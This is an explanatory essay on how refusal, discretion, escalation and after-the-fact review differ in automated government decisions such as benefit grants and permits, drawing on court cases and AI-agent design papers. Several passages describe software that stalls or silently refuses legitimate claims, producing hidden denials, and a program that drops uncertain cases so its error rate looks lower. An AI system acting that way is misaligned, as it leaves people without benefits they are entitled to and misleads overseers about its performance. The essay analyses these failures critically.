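# Refusal, discretion, escalation and review after the fact in automated government decisions

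## What do refusal, discretion, escalation and review mean in a government decision?

Public bodies in many countries use software to make, or largely make, decisions about individual people and firms, such as whether a family gets a cash benefit, a traveller may board a plane, or a business receives its licence. This software is usually called an automated decision system. Four ideas recur in arguments about how these systems should behave. Refusal is when a system declines to act on a case. Discretion is the choice the law may leave between several outcomes. Escalation is when a system passes a case to a human, who then decides it. Post-hoc review is when somebody checks a decision after it has taken effect. Each gives the affected person different protection and a different party to hold responsible, so it is a mistake to treat them as the same thing by calling them all "a human in the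 loop", as people often do.

### From application to remedy

An administrative decision applies the law to one person's case. Citron's 2008 law review article *Technological Due Process*, on which much of the present debate builds, uses the American term adjudication for agency action towards people in their individual capacity. Rulemaking, by contrast, sets policy for large numbers of people at once. American courts have long required different protections for the two. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver owed due process to property owners whom it had charged a special tax because of their particular situations. In 1915 Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule covers more than a few people, it is impracticable to give each of them a direct voice in adopting it.

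South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month to working-age adults who have almost nothing, shows the usual stages of an individual decision. About 8 million people receive it, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*, and an appeal court has heard the government's appeal against a 2025 judgment that found several of the grant's rules invalid, but has reserved its decision. Under the regulations, as Twala (2025) sets them out for the High Court in Pretoria in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, people can apply only through an online platform. To check that an applicant's income is within the limit of R624 a month, the social security agency may use the applicant's own declaration, a screening questionnaire, a search of government databases and a check with the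 banks. The agency then decides. An applicant who disagrees has 90 days from the date of the decision to appeal to an independent tribunal, but may not show the tribunal anything that the agency did not already have. After the tribunal, the applicant can go to court. Auditors work separately and examine many decisions together, sometimes years later.

Software can enter at any of these points. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, order the possible uses from mild to full automation, with American unemployment insurance as their case. The mildest is text recognition, which turns a scanned form into something an adjudicator can read easily. Next come programs that look for errors in draft decisions, sort similar claims into batches or flag possible fraud. Then come programs that propose a decision for a human to check, and finally full "auto-adjudication",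 in which no human looks at the claim.

The term "automated decision system" has to cover software that largely shapes a decision as well as software that makes one. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loan officer who may lend only to people with a credit score above 580. When the software reports a score of 580, the officer signs the rejection, but the score has already determined the outcome.

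Citron sorts systems by the role a human plays in the decision. Some run without a human, such as the program that enrols children for free school lunches by matching school rolls against benefit records. Others decide first and allow an appeal afterwards, leave part of the decision to an official, or only advise citizens on what they might be entitled to. This classification describes systems well, but it is less useful to an applicant who wants to know what happened to one application, since the same system can pay one person at once, send another's file to an official and leave a third person's file untouched.

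### Money for a funeral

In Daily Maverick, Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa of the Centre for Applied Legal Studies at Wits University describe a case in which relatives send money for an aunt's funeral to the bank account of an unemployed family member. After the funeral, that person applies for the grant. The application fails because an automated bank check finds the deposit, and the applicant has no opportunity to explain what the money was for.

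The case is hypothetical and comes from one side of the litigation. The writers' own centre represented an organisation that joined to criticise the grant's design. The case still describes the rule fairly, because the state itself defended counting gifts and loans as means and warned that leaving out substantial ones could raise the cost of the grant by as much as R60 billion a year.

In this case, refusal would mean that the software stops when it finds the deposit, and the applicant gets neither a payment nor a rejection. If the law let the agency disregard a one-off gift, paying and not paying would both be lawful, and whoever chose between them would be exercising discretion. Escalation would mean that the software sends the open file to a caseworker, who has to decide it and can call the applicant to ask about the money. Post-hoc review would mean that the software rejects the application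 and a tribunal hears about the funeral two months later. In the lawyers' version, the applicant gets none of the first three. An appeal exists, but it is a poor one for this applicant, who was never asked about the money and may not bring the explanation to the tribunal now.

### Denial, refusal and the other terms

A denial is a decision that rejects a person's claim or application. In a refusal, the system declines to carry out an instruction or process a case, which leaves the claim undecided. In official and scholarly writing, "refusal" can mean either. For example, in the 2026 comparative study *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini writes of a person challenging an "automatic refusal", meaning a denial.

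The difference matters because the South African applicant's 90 days to appeal run from the date of a denial, and a refusal does not start them. An applicant whose case has stopped may wait for months without a decision to appeal against, and will be as short of food as after a denial.

A refusal can have the same effect as a denial. In 2005, Florida accepted applications for public assistance only online, and the form's menu had no option for a relative seeking benefits on a child's behalf. Eligibility workers could not work around this because there was no other way to apply. Citron calls the result a denial that violated state law. Strictly, though, nobody had rejected the families' claims, because the form had prevented them from making any.

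Discretion is authority to choose between two or more outcomes that the law allows in the same case. A question can be hard without giving an official discretion. In the South African case, the two sides disagreed about whether the funeral money counted as "income". The applicants said that income means money a person receives regularly, while the state read the word far more broadly. But each side claimed that the law had one right answer. An official who works out that answer is interpreting the law, and has no choice of outcome once the meaning is settled and the sum has been compared with R624. If the regulations had said that the agency "may" pay despite a deposit, the official would have had a choice. Citron treats "may" in a statute as an explicit signal of discretion. The actual regulations say that the agency "may use" declarations, questionnaires and bank checks to test an applicant's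 means, so it had some choice about which evidence to consult but very little about the outcome that followed.

Escalation means passing an undecided case to a human who has the duty and the power to decide it. Florida escalated one issue within a case when someone on cash assistance reached the state's time limit. The software could not determine whether "hardship" justified an extension, so an eligibility worker interviewed the person by telephone, decided the point and entered the answer. In Colorado, a benefits website for two years told people who needed emergency help to call a toll-free number. The number led to a menu of nine choices, none of which offered help with food stamps or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Reaching a human on that line would have counted as escalation only if that human could decide something.

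Post-hoc review is scrutiny of a decision after it has taken effect, through an appeal, reconsideration, court case or audit. Citron gives the example of a medical provider who bills Medicaid for twelve services where state policy generally covers ten. The system immediately pays for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances would justify the other two, and the provider can then request a human review. The provider can probably carry the cost of two services while waiting. A person who applied for R370 a month because there was no food in the house formally has the same safeguard but is less able to wait for it.

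Audit also belongs under this heading, though it may not help any particular person. Martin and colleagues recommend that agencies regularly check a random sample of a system's outputs for correctness and fairness. Such a check could reveal that the bank check often misclassifies gifts as wages. It would help the bereaved applicant only if their file were in the sample or the agency reopened similar cases.

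### How the four combine

The four terms describe different aspects of a decision, so more than one can apply to the same case. Discretion is how much choice the law leaves to the decision-maker. Refusal and escalation concern whether the software decides the case itself. Review concerns what happens after the case is decided.

All four can therefore occur in a single application. The software finds the deposit, stops processing the claim and sends the file to a caseworker. The law allows the caseworker to overlook a one-off gift, but the caseworker chooses not to, and the agency denies the claim. A tribunal later sets the denial aside. The question of whether "the system refused the grant" therefore covers at least three events, with software responsible for one and a named official for another.

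These can also occur separately. If a system refuses to decide a case and doesn't escalate it, the file stalls. Escalation without discretion is common and quite useful, as when the caseworker only has to find out what the money was and the law determines the rest. Somebody chose the software's weights and thresholds in advance, so discretion can exist with no human present when it runs, whether or not the law should permit that. Ferrari Zumbini describes this as discretion moving from the individual file to the earlier design of the program.

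### Due process and accountability

Two further ideas explain why it matters which of the four took place. The first is due process, the procedural protection that the state owes a person before or after it acts against them, chiefly notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decider. In Goldberg v. Kelly and other cases of the 1970s, the US Supreme Court held that people must have notice and a chance to speak "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". The protection required varies, as courts weigh the government's interest, including the cost, against what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the likely value of an extra safeguard.

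For the funeral deposit, a useful notice would state what sum the bank check found, on what day, and that the agency counted it as income. That would give the applicant something to answer, which the bare words "application rejected" do not. Ferrari Zumbini's study examined how a range of legal systems would treat a similar case, in which a platform tells an applicant that they are not entitled to a bonus and gives no reason. Nearly all of them would treat the decision as unlawful.

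Accountability means that an identifiable party has a duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences or order correction. It differs from due process because the explanation need not go to the person the decision hurt.

Colorado is the clearest case in Citron's article. In September 2004 the state launched a benefits system into which programmers had written incorrect versions of the rules, more than nine hundred of them by April 2007. One imposed income and asset limits on Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer that appeared in neither federal nor state law. The error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent in 2005, against a national rate of about 5.5 per cent. The state was accountable to its auditor, who found at least one error in 72 per cent of a sample of food stamp applications, and to the federal government,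 which sought more than ten million dollars from it for overpaid food stamps. But claimants had very little due process. Their notices gave no proper reasons or contradicted one another, and caseworkers could not check a file for errors because the system kept no record of the rules and facts behind each result. Lawyers brought a class action on the claimants' behalf, which was still running when Citron wrote.

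Citron concluded from such failures that when programmers alter a rule while translating it into code, the software makes policy and decides individual cases in the same step, without the safeguards of either. Her remedies include a log of the facts and rules behind every automated decision, testing before launch, public source code, and training for hearing officers who might otherwise presume the computer is right.

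Martin and colleagues doubt that failures like these justify one fixed set of safeguards for every use of AI. They want the amount of process to match the risk, and they point out that the human alternative is often bad. In 2022, nearly half of the denials in the US food stamp programme either rested on an incorrect human decision or lacked proper notice. This is a strong argument against treating an official's involvement as protection in itself, but a weaker one for doing without notice and reasons, which those applicants also lacked.

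Due process without accountability is probably easier to overlook. Suppose a tribunal with wider powers than the South African one hears about the funeral and orders payment. The applicant has had a fair hearing. But if nobody has to explain why the bank check doesn't distinguish gifts from wages, the check stays as it is, and the next family to collect money for a burial gets the same denial.

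## How can one tell which of the four has happened?

An applicant whose grant has not arrived usually cannot see whether software rejected the claim, stopped working on it or sent it to a caseworker. Official labels don't help much, because agencies, courts and engineers use words such as "deny" and "review" differently. Four questions about the case itself are more reliable. The answers can change from week to week, so anyone asking should first choose which date the questions cover.

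### Has the person's legal position changed, or will it change if time runs out?

A denial settles what the person is entitled to, while a refusal leaves it open. Courts draw a similar line when they decide which government acts a person can challenge. In December 1980 the European Commission told IBM that it had opened a competition case against the company, and sent it a statement of objections listing the suspected infringements. IBM asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul both steps, partly because they forced it to defend itself by a deadline or risk a fine. In *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of the European Communities* (1981), the court held that neither step was a decision IBM could challenge. A measure of any form can be challenged if it has binding legal effects that clearly alter someone's position, but a purely preparatory step cannot.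 The court considered the greater risk of a fine a practical consequence rather than a legal one.

By the same reasoning, a flag on a benefit file is distinct from the decision that follows it. Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) describes a real funeral case from Serbia, where the government's Social Card registry combines records on people who receive social assistance. Mirjana, a recipient, could not afford her daughter's funeral in February 2023, so a human rights organisation paid 20,000 dinars (about 170 euros) into her account. The registry flagged the money as income, which did not by itself change her entitlement. She lost it through the decision of the local Centre for Social Work, which told her that she no longer qualified.

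American courts ask whether the agency has finished deciding, and whether its action determines rights or has legal consequences. In 2016 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a formal finding by the Army Corps of Engineers met both conditions. This test dates from 1997 and, according to a Legal Sidebar from the Congressional Research Service, effectively replaced one that was based partly on immediate practical impact. Practical impact would be a poor way to tell the four apart, since a stalled file can hurt an applicant as much as a denial.

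The question must also cover deadlines, because a person's position can change when nobody acts. Depending on the country's law, an undecided application may count as rejected, approved or neither. Inaction itself can also be challenged. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Sackett v. Envtl. Prot. Agency* that agency action under the federal statute includes even a "failure to act". Under the Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980), a competent body should be able to examine an authority's failure to decide within a reasonable time when no time limit exists. Individuals face deadlines too. A Serbian recipient who doesn't appeal within fifteen days must wait three months before applying again.

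### Did the law leave more than one outcome open, and who chose?

The Council of Europe describes discretion as a choice among "several legally admissible decisions". Identifying it requires reading the rule to see whether the law allows a choice and finding out who made that choice. It may have been an official handling the file or a designer who fixed the result years earlier. Both steps are necessary because the person who chose is the one who can explain why the other lawful outcome was not better.

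People also often use "discretion" to mean judgement about evidence. Amnesty International reports that before the registry, Serbian social workers had "some level of discretion" over car records, which they knew were unreliable. Scrap dealers who bought old cars from Roma families often failed to transfer the title. Under the new system, a man called Dinko lost assistance because his father was still listed as the owner of two cars sold for scrap years before. If the father no longer owned the cars, there was no legal reason to count them. The social workers had been deciding what the facts were, and those facts determined the outcome.

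The difference affects the remedy. Serbia's Social Card Law makes the registry the authoritative source of data and leaves recipients to correct any error in the original database. Dinko's family needed someone with authority to find that the record was wrong, and giving social workers more latitude over outcomes would not have helped them much.

### Does a named office now have the duty, the power and the information to decide?

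While a claim is still open, the system has escalated it if a particular office must decide it, can decide it either way, and has what it needs to do so. If any of these conditions is missing, the system has only refused. An office with no duty to decide can leave the file in a queue, and one without the power to decide can only pass it on. An official who sees only the software's finding can do little more than repeat it.

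The software also stops when it escalates a case, so in a loose sense every escalation begins with a refusal. It is clearer to use "refusal" only for a stop after which nobody has the case in this full sense.

By this standard, asking the applicant for information is a refusal, because the applicant cannot decide the claim. It is often a sensible one, since the applicant may be the only person who knows what the money was for. Research on AI agents (software that carries out actions as well as producing text) often puts such requests in the same category as other ways of stopping. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, counts both explicit refusals and requests for clarification as "abstention". It does not count a silent halt, which gives an applicant the least to act on.

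*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) separates the possibilities more usefully. The agent it describes pauses when a specific requirement is unmet, records what is missing, and then asks the user, runs one limited check or hands the matter over. If someone tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus", it should ask which Sarah, how much and why. In a benefits office, the applicant has to take the next step if the agent asks them a question, but the agency has to take it if the agent hands the matter over.

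Handing a matter to more software is not escalation either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that gives one of four verdicts on an agent's action: allow, deny, escalate or forward. "Escalate" sends the matter to a designated responsible person, whereas "forward" sends it to another part of the control software.

Serbia is a difficult case because the ministry and recipients disagree about whether social workers can set aside the registry's flags. The registry flags discrepancies and grades each one red, yellow or green for urgency, and a social worker must investigate. The ministry told Amnesty International that social workers have full autonomy. Recipients said staff had told them that the system in Belgrade had decided and that staff could do nothing. Amnesty interviewed 21 recipients, all of whom had lost support, so the interviews cannot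 show how often social workers set a flag aside. If social workers could do so, Mirjana's flag was an escalation that went badly; otherwise, the software in effect denied her claim.

### Did the effect come before the scrutiny?

Approval and review differ in whether the scrutiny comes before or after a decision takes effect. National audit offices make the same distinction for public spending. The *Declarations of Lima and Mexico* set out the principles of INTOSAI, their international organisation, and the 1977 Lima text compares the two kinds of scrutiny. Checking beforehand can prevent damage, but it creates excessive work and blurs responsibility, presumably because an office that approved a payment shares the blame for it. Checking afterwards makes it clearer who is responsible and may lead to compensation.

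That comparison is about protecting public funds, and the balance looks different to someone living on a benefit. Mirjana's appeal was a review, since her assistance had already stopped. She won on the second attempt, after months without state support. The A 11 Initiative's *Social Card continues to push poor people out* (2026) reports only 1,818 appeals since the registry began, while more than 60,000 people lost assistance. The larger number appears to be the net fall in recipients, which would include people who found work, so the two figures do not give an appeal rate. Even so, most removals seem to have taken effect without any review.

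### The funeral deposit under six designs

The table applies the four questions to the applicant who received funeral money from relatives in their bank account. The third column is filled in on the assumption that the law lets the agency overlook a one-off gift, since otherwise nobody has any discretion over the outcome.

| Design | Has the legal position changed? | Who has discretion over the gift? | Which of the four does it contain? |
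|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic denial | Yes, at once | Whoever wrote the rule | Discretion built into the rule; review only if the applicant appeals |
| Request for information: the software stops and asks about the money | No, unless a deadline for replying runs out | Nobody has used it yet | Refusal until the applicant answers |
| Referral to a caseworker who can decide | No | The caseworker | Escalation, with discretion |
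| Referral that becomes a denial after 30 days | Not until day 30 | The caseworker, then whoever set the deadline rule | Escalation, with discretion; after day 30, review only if the applicant appeals |
| Payment now, check later | Yes, in the applicant's favour | Whoever wrote the rule, then the checker if the law allows a choice about recovery | Discretion, then review |
| Suspension of an existing recipient's payments during a check | Yes for the payments, no for the underlying entitlement | Whoever wrote the suspension rule, then the checker | Discretion; escalation if a caseworker must decide, otherwise refusal; review of the suspension if the check can restore missed payments |

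A plain referral and a referral with a 30-day limit look the same on the first day, because in both a caseworker has an open file and can telephone the applicant. They differ in the default outcome, which is what happens to the claim if nobody acts before a deadline. If a busy office leaves the file alone, the claim is delayed under a plain referral but denied under one with the 30-day limit. Calling both "referral to a human" hides this difference, which is the fact most important to the applicant.

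When an agency pays first and checks later, the state bears the financial risk of waiting. If the deposit turns out to be wages, the agency has to recover the money or write it off. The applicant may also face a debt, so the agency still needs to give them notice and a chance to explain when it checks.

Suspension is harder to classify because it stops payments but leaves open whether the grant will end. The IBM judgment suggests that suspension has a legal effect of its own, though agencies tend to describe it as a pause during which they have decided nothing. The court contrasted the statement of objections with an interim notice that removes a company's existing protection against fines, and it treated the loss of that protection as a legal effect. A recipient entitled to monthly payments likewise loses something when they stop, even though the agency has yet to decide whether to end the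 grant. The check comes after the suspension but before any decision to end the grant.

### Required conditions and weighted scores

Engineers have to distinguish the same possibilities when they decide what an AI agent may do without permission. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, proposes that designers list the conditions that a proposed action must meet, such as sufficient evidence or proper authority. The software checks each condition and records 1 if it holds or 0 if it fails. The action goes ahead only if every result is 1, and otherwise the outcome is "non-action".

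Many systems use a weighted score instead. Each signal x has a value between 0 and 1 and a weight w that cannot be negative. The software adds up w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and proceeds if the total reaches a threshold, θ. Lavi offers a short proof that such a score cannot guarantee what the rule guarantees:

1. Take an action that fails one required condition.
2. Let the other signals be high enough for their weighted total to reach θ without it.
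3. The score now allows the action and the rule blocks it, so the two systems are not equivalent.

Suppose the agency wants three things to be true before it rejects the funeral applicant: the bank has confirmed the deposit (weight 0.4), the account belongs to the applicant (0.4), and the applicant has had a chance to explain (0.2). If the threshold is 0.7, the first two conditions are enough, since they add up to 0.8. The agency would then reject an applicant whom nobody has asked for an explanation, which it would not do under Lavi's rule.

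The second step of the proof assumes that the other weights alone can reach the threshold. If the agency raises the threshold to 1, the score allows a rejection only when all three conditions hold fully, as the rule does. Lavi addresses this in a corollary, which states that no choice of weights works unless it turns the score into a system of hard conditions. This is a fair answer, and it gives auditors a simple check. They can set a safeguard's points to zero and see whether the remaining points still reach the threshold. If they do, the safeguard is optional, even if the manual lists it as required.

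The proof depends only on the difference between acting and not acting, so Lavi groups three outcomes as non-action: deferring, escalating and requesting information. These are quite different for the funeral applicant, because only escalation gives a caseworker the duty to decide. Deferral may leave the file with nobody, and a request for information leaves the next step to the applicant. In Lavi's example, a platform is about to disable an account on strong but unverified signals, and the rule produces either escalation or a request for information. The account stays open in both cases, so delay doesn't harm the user as it would someone waiting for a first payment.

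The rule's effect on a claimant therefore depends on which action it applies to. It stops the agency from turning people away until every safeguard is in place when it applies to rejections, but when it applies to payments, one missing document blocks the money, however strong the rest of the claim is.

### Permit, defer and deny

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint between an AI agent and the systems it can affect. When the agent proposes an action, the software rewrites it in a standard form so that differently worded requests to do the same thing look identical. It then checks the action against the current policies and the state of the system, and returns one of three answers. "Permit" lets the action run, "defer" suspends it until, for example, a human approves it or a waiting period ends, and "deny" ends the attempt.

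Humans take part only through "defer". Their approval becomes a new fact in the system's state, and the software runs the check again. An official could therefore approve a payment and find it still blocked if a policy has changed in the meantime. Fatmi also leaves the escalation path for others to design. To turn "defer" into escalation in the sense used here, an agency would have to add an office with a duty to decide, and write its policies so that the office's decision settles the matter.

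"Deny" is the more misleading word, because it blocks an action by the software and does not reject a citizen's claim. If the agent proposes to pay the funeral applicant and the answer is "deny", no money is paid but the claim remains undecided, so this is a refusal. If the agent proposes to reject the claim, "deny" leaves it open, and "permit" results in a denial.

The distinction matters in practice when a system fails. Fatmi's checkpoint defaults to "deny" if it cannot reach an answer, and all 200 trials with a timeout or a kill switch ended in "deny" or "defer". This is a sensible precaution against an agent that might delete a database, but in a benefits office an outage would stop every payment the agent proposes. Fatmi's model treats the state of the system as unchanged after a "deny", but the applicant's legal deadlines would keep running.

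### A signed draft and an optional referral

Suppose software drafts a letter denying a grant and an official signs it. The draft is preparatory, and the applicant's position changes only when the agency issues the signed letter. The official looked at the case before the letter was issued, so the signature is approval beforehand. If the agency calls the signature "human review", it is claiming a safeguard that the applicant has not had, namely review after the decision.

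The draft counts as an escalation if the official has the file, must reach a conclusion and can depart from the draft, because the official has then received an undecided case with a recommendation attached. If the official can only sign, the denial is still automatic despite the extra step, and the European court's insistence on substance over form supports this view.

Under Australian law, such a letter may not be a decision at all. According to Blycha and colleagues, a majority of the Full Federal Court held in 2018 that a computer-generated letter did not record a decision, because an authorised officer must reach a conclusion through a mental process. On that view, a letter that no officer adopted might leave the claim open, even though the applicant would read it as a denial and probably give up.

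The other hard case is a system that the law permits either to decide a claim itself or to refer it. *Discretionary power (Administrative)*, a glossary entry from ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, defines discretion to include the choice "to act or not act". That supports treating the choice to refer as discretionary, even if the law leaves only one correct answer on whether to grant the claim. The Council of Europe's wording fits less well because it describes a choice between decisions, and a referral is normally a step towards a decision.

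The broader definition is more useful here because the route can determine the result. Suppose two people receive the same funeral money. The system refers one to a caseworker, who learns about the aunt and approves the grant. It rejects the other automatically. The successful case involved both discretion and escalation, while the other involved only the discretion of whoever set the threshold for referral. If the law instead required the agency to refer every possible gift to a caseworker, nobody would have had that choice, and the second applicant could object that the agency had skipped a step it owed them.

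## When does a system's failure to act count as a decision against someone?

When the state fails to act, it hurts people who need something from it and helps those it might otherwise fine. A baker who has applied for a permit to open a shop must keep it shut until an agency grants the permit, and someone who has applied for a benefit receives no payment until an agency awards it.

A private firm that ignores an enquiry has usually broken no duty, and the customer can try a competitor. If city hall ignores a baker's application, the baker has nowhere else to apply. This is a good reason for the law to require public bodies to decide applications, as it often does, though they may still refuse them.

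When an agency fails in this duty, its silence may count as a denial, an approval or no decision at all, according to ACA-Europe's *Seminar in Riga on 27 April 2023* (2023), a report on a meeting about inactive authorities. The baker needs to know which applies, because she should appeal against a denial, open the shop after an approval, and sue for an answer if there is no decision.

### What silence means in European law

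The Council of Europe's *Recommendation Rec(2004)20* (2004), which advises governments on court review of administrative acts, counts a "refusal to act or an omission to do so" as such an act if the authority has to carry out a procedure in response to a request. It recommends that courts be able to review all administrative acts, order the authority to perform its duty, and grant the applicant provisional protection during the case.

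Under this part of the definition, a failure to act counts as a decision only if someone made a request. An applicant whose online form will not submit can therefore lose the benefit and also be unable to show that a decision was made against them, since there may be no record that they asked for it.

The right to challenge silence also leaves open what happens to the claim in the meantime, which national laws settle in different ways.

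Under a deemed denial, a claim counts as rejected once the deadline for deciding it passes. This gives the applicant something to appeal against, but nobody may have examined the claim, so the applicant may have no reasons to answer. If the time for appealing starts on the same day, someone still waiting for a letter may also lose the right to appeal.

A deemed approval has the opposite effect. Germany's version is in section 42a of its Administrative Procedure Act, the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* (1976). In the 2021 text it works as follows:

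1. Another law must order it for the type of permit in question, and the application must be specific enough.
2. The authority has three months, unless a law sets a different period. The clock starts when the complete documents arrive.
3. The authority may extend the period once if the case is difficult. It must give reasons and tell the applicant in time.
4. If the period ends without a decision, the permit counts as granted. The applicant can demand a certificate confirming this.

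An automated system could defeat the mechanism at the second step by marking the baker's file as incomplete because it cannot read a scanned floor plan. The authority could then say that the three months never started. The Act partly addresses this by requiring an authority that receives an electronic document it cannot process to tell the sender without delay and explain its technical requirements.

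Deemed approval also has a limited scope. The Act does not cover procedures under Germany's Social Code, so people claiming benefits under that code cannot rely on section 42a. ACA-Europe's *The judge and inert administration. Administrative discretionary power* (2023), which contains Germany's answers to a questionnaire for the Riga meeting, describes the rule's main purpose as simplifying procedures rather than protecting individuals. Only a few laws activate the rule. For example, a railway may start operating if the authority has not objected within six weeks, but a freedom of information request is not deemed approved when the reply is late.

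Deemed approval protects the applicant but may harm other people. Germany's answers list the import of infectious material among the areas with deemed approval, where an approval that nobody has considered could be dangerous. A neighbour can challenge a deemed permit, but the time limit starts when the permit comes into existence, which may happen without any announcement.

Germany's government wants to make deemed approval the default for permits instead of the exception. It promised a bill for the last quarter of 2026 in its *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026). Under the interior ministry's draft, as described in Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten*, every permit would count as granted after three months unless a law provided otherwise. Documents would count as complete one month after the application arrived, which would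 largely solve the problem of the unreadable floor plan. The cabinet had not adopted the draft by 3 December 2026, but *Bürokratieabbau*, an article on a German financial news site, gave the following week as the expected date.

The same article reports that the main industry federation fears exceptions will weaken the rule. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *„Genehmigungsfiktion“: Ist das der Turbo für die Verwaltung?* (2026) reports a more basic objection from experts, who warn that a strict time limit could lengthen procedures. For example, an authority could deny every doubtful application just before the deadline and leave the applicants to start again. Automation would make this easy, since a program could send a denial for each unfinished file on the last night.

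### Suing over silence

In Germany, an authority's silence is neither a denial nor an approval unless a special rule applies. Germany concedes in its answers to ACA-Europe that the applicant is still left without the decision they wanted. After a reasonable wait, normally at least three months, the applicant can go to court. Because there is no denial to challenge, they ask the court for either the permit itself or a decision of any kind.

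The court can decide the matter itself only if the law leaves the authority no discretion. Otherwise it can order the authority to decide, though without setting a date, and an authority that ignores the order may face financial penalties. Discretion therefore limits what a person can get from a court even when no official has exercised it. For example, the court can grant a permit to someone who is clearly entitled to it, but not to someone whose application depends on an official's judgment.

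The European Union treats its own institutions in a similar way under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The person first calls on the institution to act, and can sue if it has not stated its position within two months. *Silence of the EU Authorities* (Eliantonio, 2020) explains that this lets the court review whether the inaction was lawful without treating the silence as a positive or negative decision. That suits a stalled file quite well, because the applicant doesn't have to argue that somebody rejected the claim. But winning the case may only send the claim back to the institution for a decision.

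### Required decisions and choices not to enforce

American courts can compel a federal agency to take action that it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The U.S. Supreme Court set limits on this power in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). An environmental group complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting people drive off-road vehicles on land under study as possible wilderness, although a statute required the bureau not to let such land deteriorate. The court rejected the claim, holding that a person can sue over inaction only if the agency failed to take a discrete action that the law requires. The statute let the bureau choose how to meet its goal, and the court wanted to protect that choice from undue interference by judges.

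In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an agency's choice not to enforce the law against a third party. Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection argued that the Food and Drug Administration should have required approval of the drugs for that use. A lower court agreed, finding that there was law against which to judge the agency, but the Supreme Court reversed. According to ELR's summary, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that a decision not to enforce is within the agency's discretion and therefore not reviewable.

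In a later brief defending the nuclear regulator, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that courts often have no standard for judging an agency's choice not to enforce. It said statutes authorising an agency to act, by contrast, usually give clear guidelines on when to do so, which a court can use to judge the agency.

Suppose a federal housing agency uses one program to process both applications for rent support and tenants' complaints about unsafe buildings, and the program loses one of each. If the statute requires a decision on every application, the first tenant has a good claim under *Norton*, because a decision on one file is about as discrete as an action can be. The second tenant wants the agency to act against a landlord, and *Heckler* probably bars that claim, even though the same software fault caused both failures.

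The second tenant can argue that *Heckler* concerned an agency that had exercised its discretion, whereas no one decided to lose a complaint in a server crash. It is hard to see why a presumption that protects an agency's judgement about priorities should also protect its accidents. But the tenant would still have to identify something the agency was required to do, such as examine every complaint. An agency that wants to rely on *Heckler* would be wise to record who set the rule for closing complaints, and why.

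*Norton* also makes it hard to challenge the program as a whole. If the program drops a tenth of all applications, a demand that the agency build a better one looks like the broad "programmatic attack" that the court ruled out. Applicants can still demand decisions on their own files, but this only helps those who know that their file is stuck and can find a lawyer. An audit would probably help the other applicants more than a lawsuit would.

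### Why a system declines a case

Software may decline a case because data are missing, something has broken, it has no authority to decide, or the result is too uncertain. Any of these can be a good reason to stop, but any can also produce a hidden denial, a refusal that harms the applicant as much as a denial would but gives them no decision to appeal. Refusing an official's order is a separate matter, since it need not involve a citizen's claim.

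Missing data do the most damage when the form itself prevents someone from applying. Florida's online application, for example, had no option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf. Other forms may require a street address from someone who lives in a hostel, or reject a date of birth because the official record contains only a year. The applicant then cannot submit a claim at all, though the designer probably thinks of this as routine validation that keeps bad data out of the database. The agency's statistics will not show these failed attempts, because they count only applications that arrived. The remedy is to accept the application with the unusual answer, record the date and resolve the problem afterwards.

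When a technical failure stalls an application, the applicant has usually done everything right. For example, a bank's server doesn't reply, and the website shows "pending" for four months. The applicant can't prove what went wrong, because only the agency has the logs. It would be fair for the agency to bear the risk, and the German Act already takes this approach to electronic decisions. If the recipient doesn't retrieve a decision within ten days of a message that it is available, it counts as undelivered and doesn't take effect against them. If there is a dispute about whether an electronically transmitted decision arrived, the agency has to prove that it did.

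When a system lacks the authority to decide a case, it is important to find out whether the agency lacks it too. If the agency can decide, its duty continues and somebody there has to take the case. If the claim belongs to a different agency, the applicant can get caught in a loop. The benefits system might send a disabled applicant to the health service, whose system sends them back, even though both systems may be applying their rules correctly. German law has long dealt with the same kind of problem among human offices. When several authorities each think they lack local jurisdiction, the supervisory authority above them decides which of them must act. Automated systems that can turn cases away need a similar office to decide who takes the case.

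Uncertainty is the most defensible of the reasons for not acting, since few people want a program to guess about their rent. But dropping uncertain cases can make a bad system look good. Imagine a program that receives 1,000 claims, decides 900 and gets 18 of those wrong, an error rate of 2 per cent. It drops the other 100 as too uncertain, and 60 of those people were entitled to money that they never receive. If the agency counts them too, the system has failed 78 people out of 1,000, or 7.8 per cent. A manager who is judged on the first figure has an incentive to let the program drop more cases. The people it drops will also tend to be those with unusual work, families or papers, because a program is most likely to be uncertain about them.

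### When the applicant is silent

Sometimes it is the applicant who fails to act. Finnish Customs made about 3.76 million decisions in 2022. It made 96 per cent of them automatically, and nearly all of those gave customers what they asked for. One exception is when a customer does nothing before a time limit expires, in which case the software issues a decision invalidating the customs declaration. The customer cannot ask for an administrative review of that decision but can submit a new declaration.

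This is better than a file that gets no further response, because there is a decision and the customer knows how to start again. It still counts against the customer under the test of legal position, even though nobody has considered the merits. That is probably acceptable for a parcel, because the importer can usually still get the goods, though a new declaration takes some time.

The same design would be much harsher for a monthly grant. A new application is a fair substitute for review only if it restores what the person lost. If it counts only from the day it arrives, a claimant whose case lapses in March and who reapplies in June loses three months' money even if the second claim succeeds.

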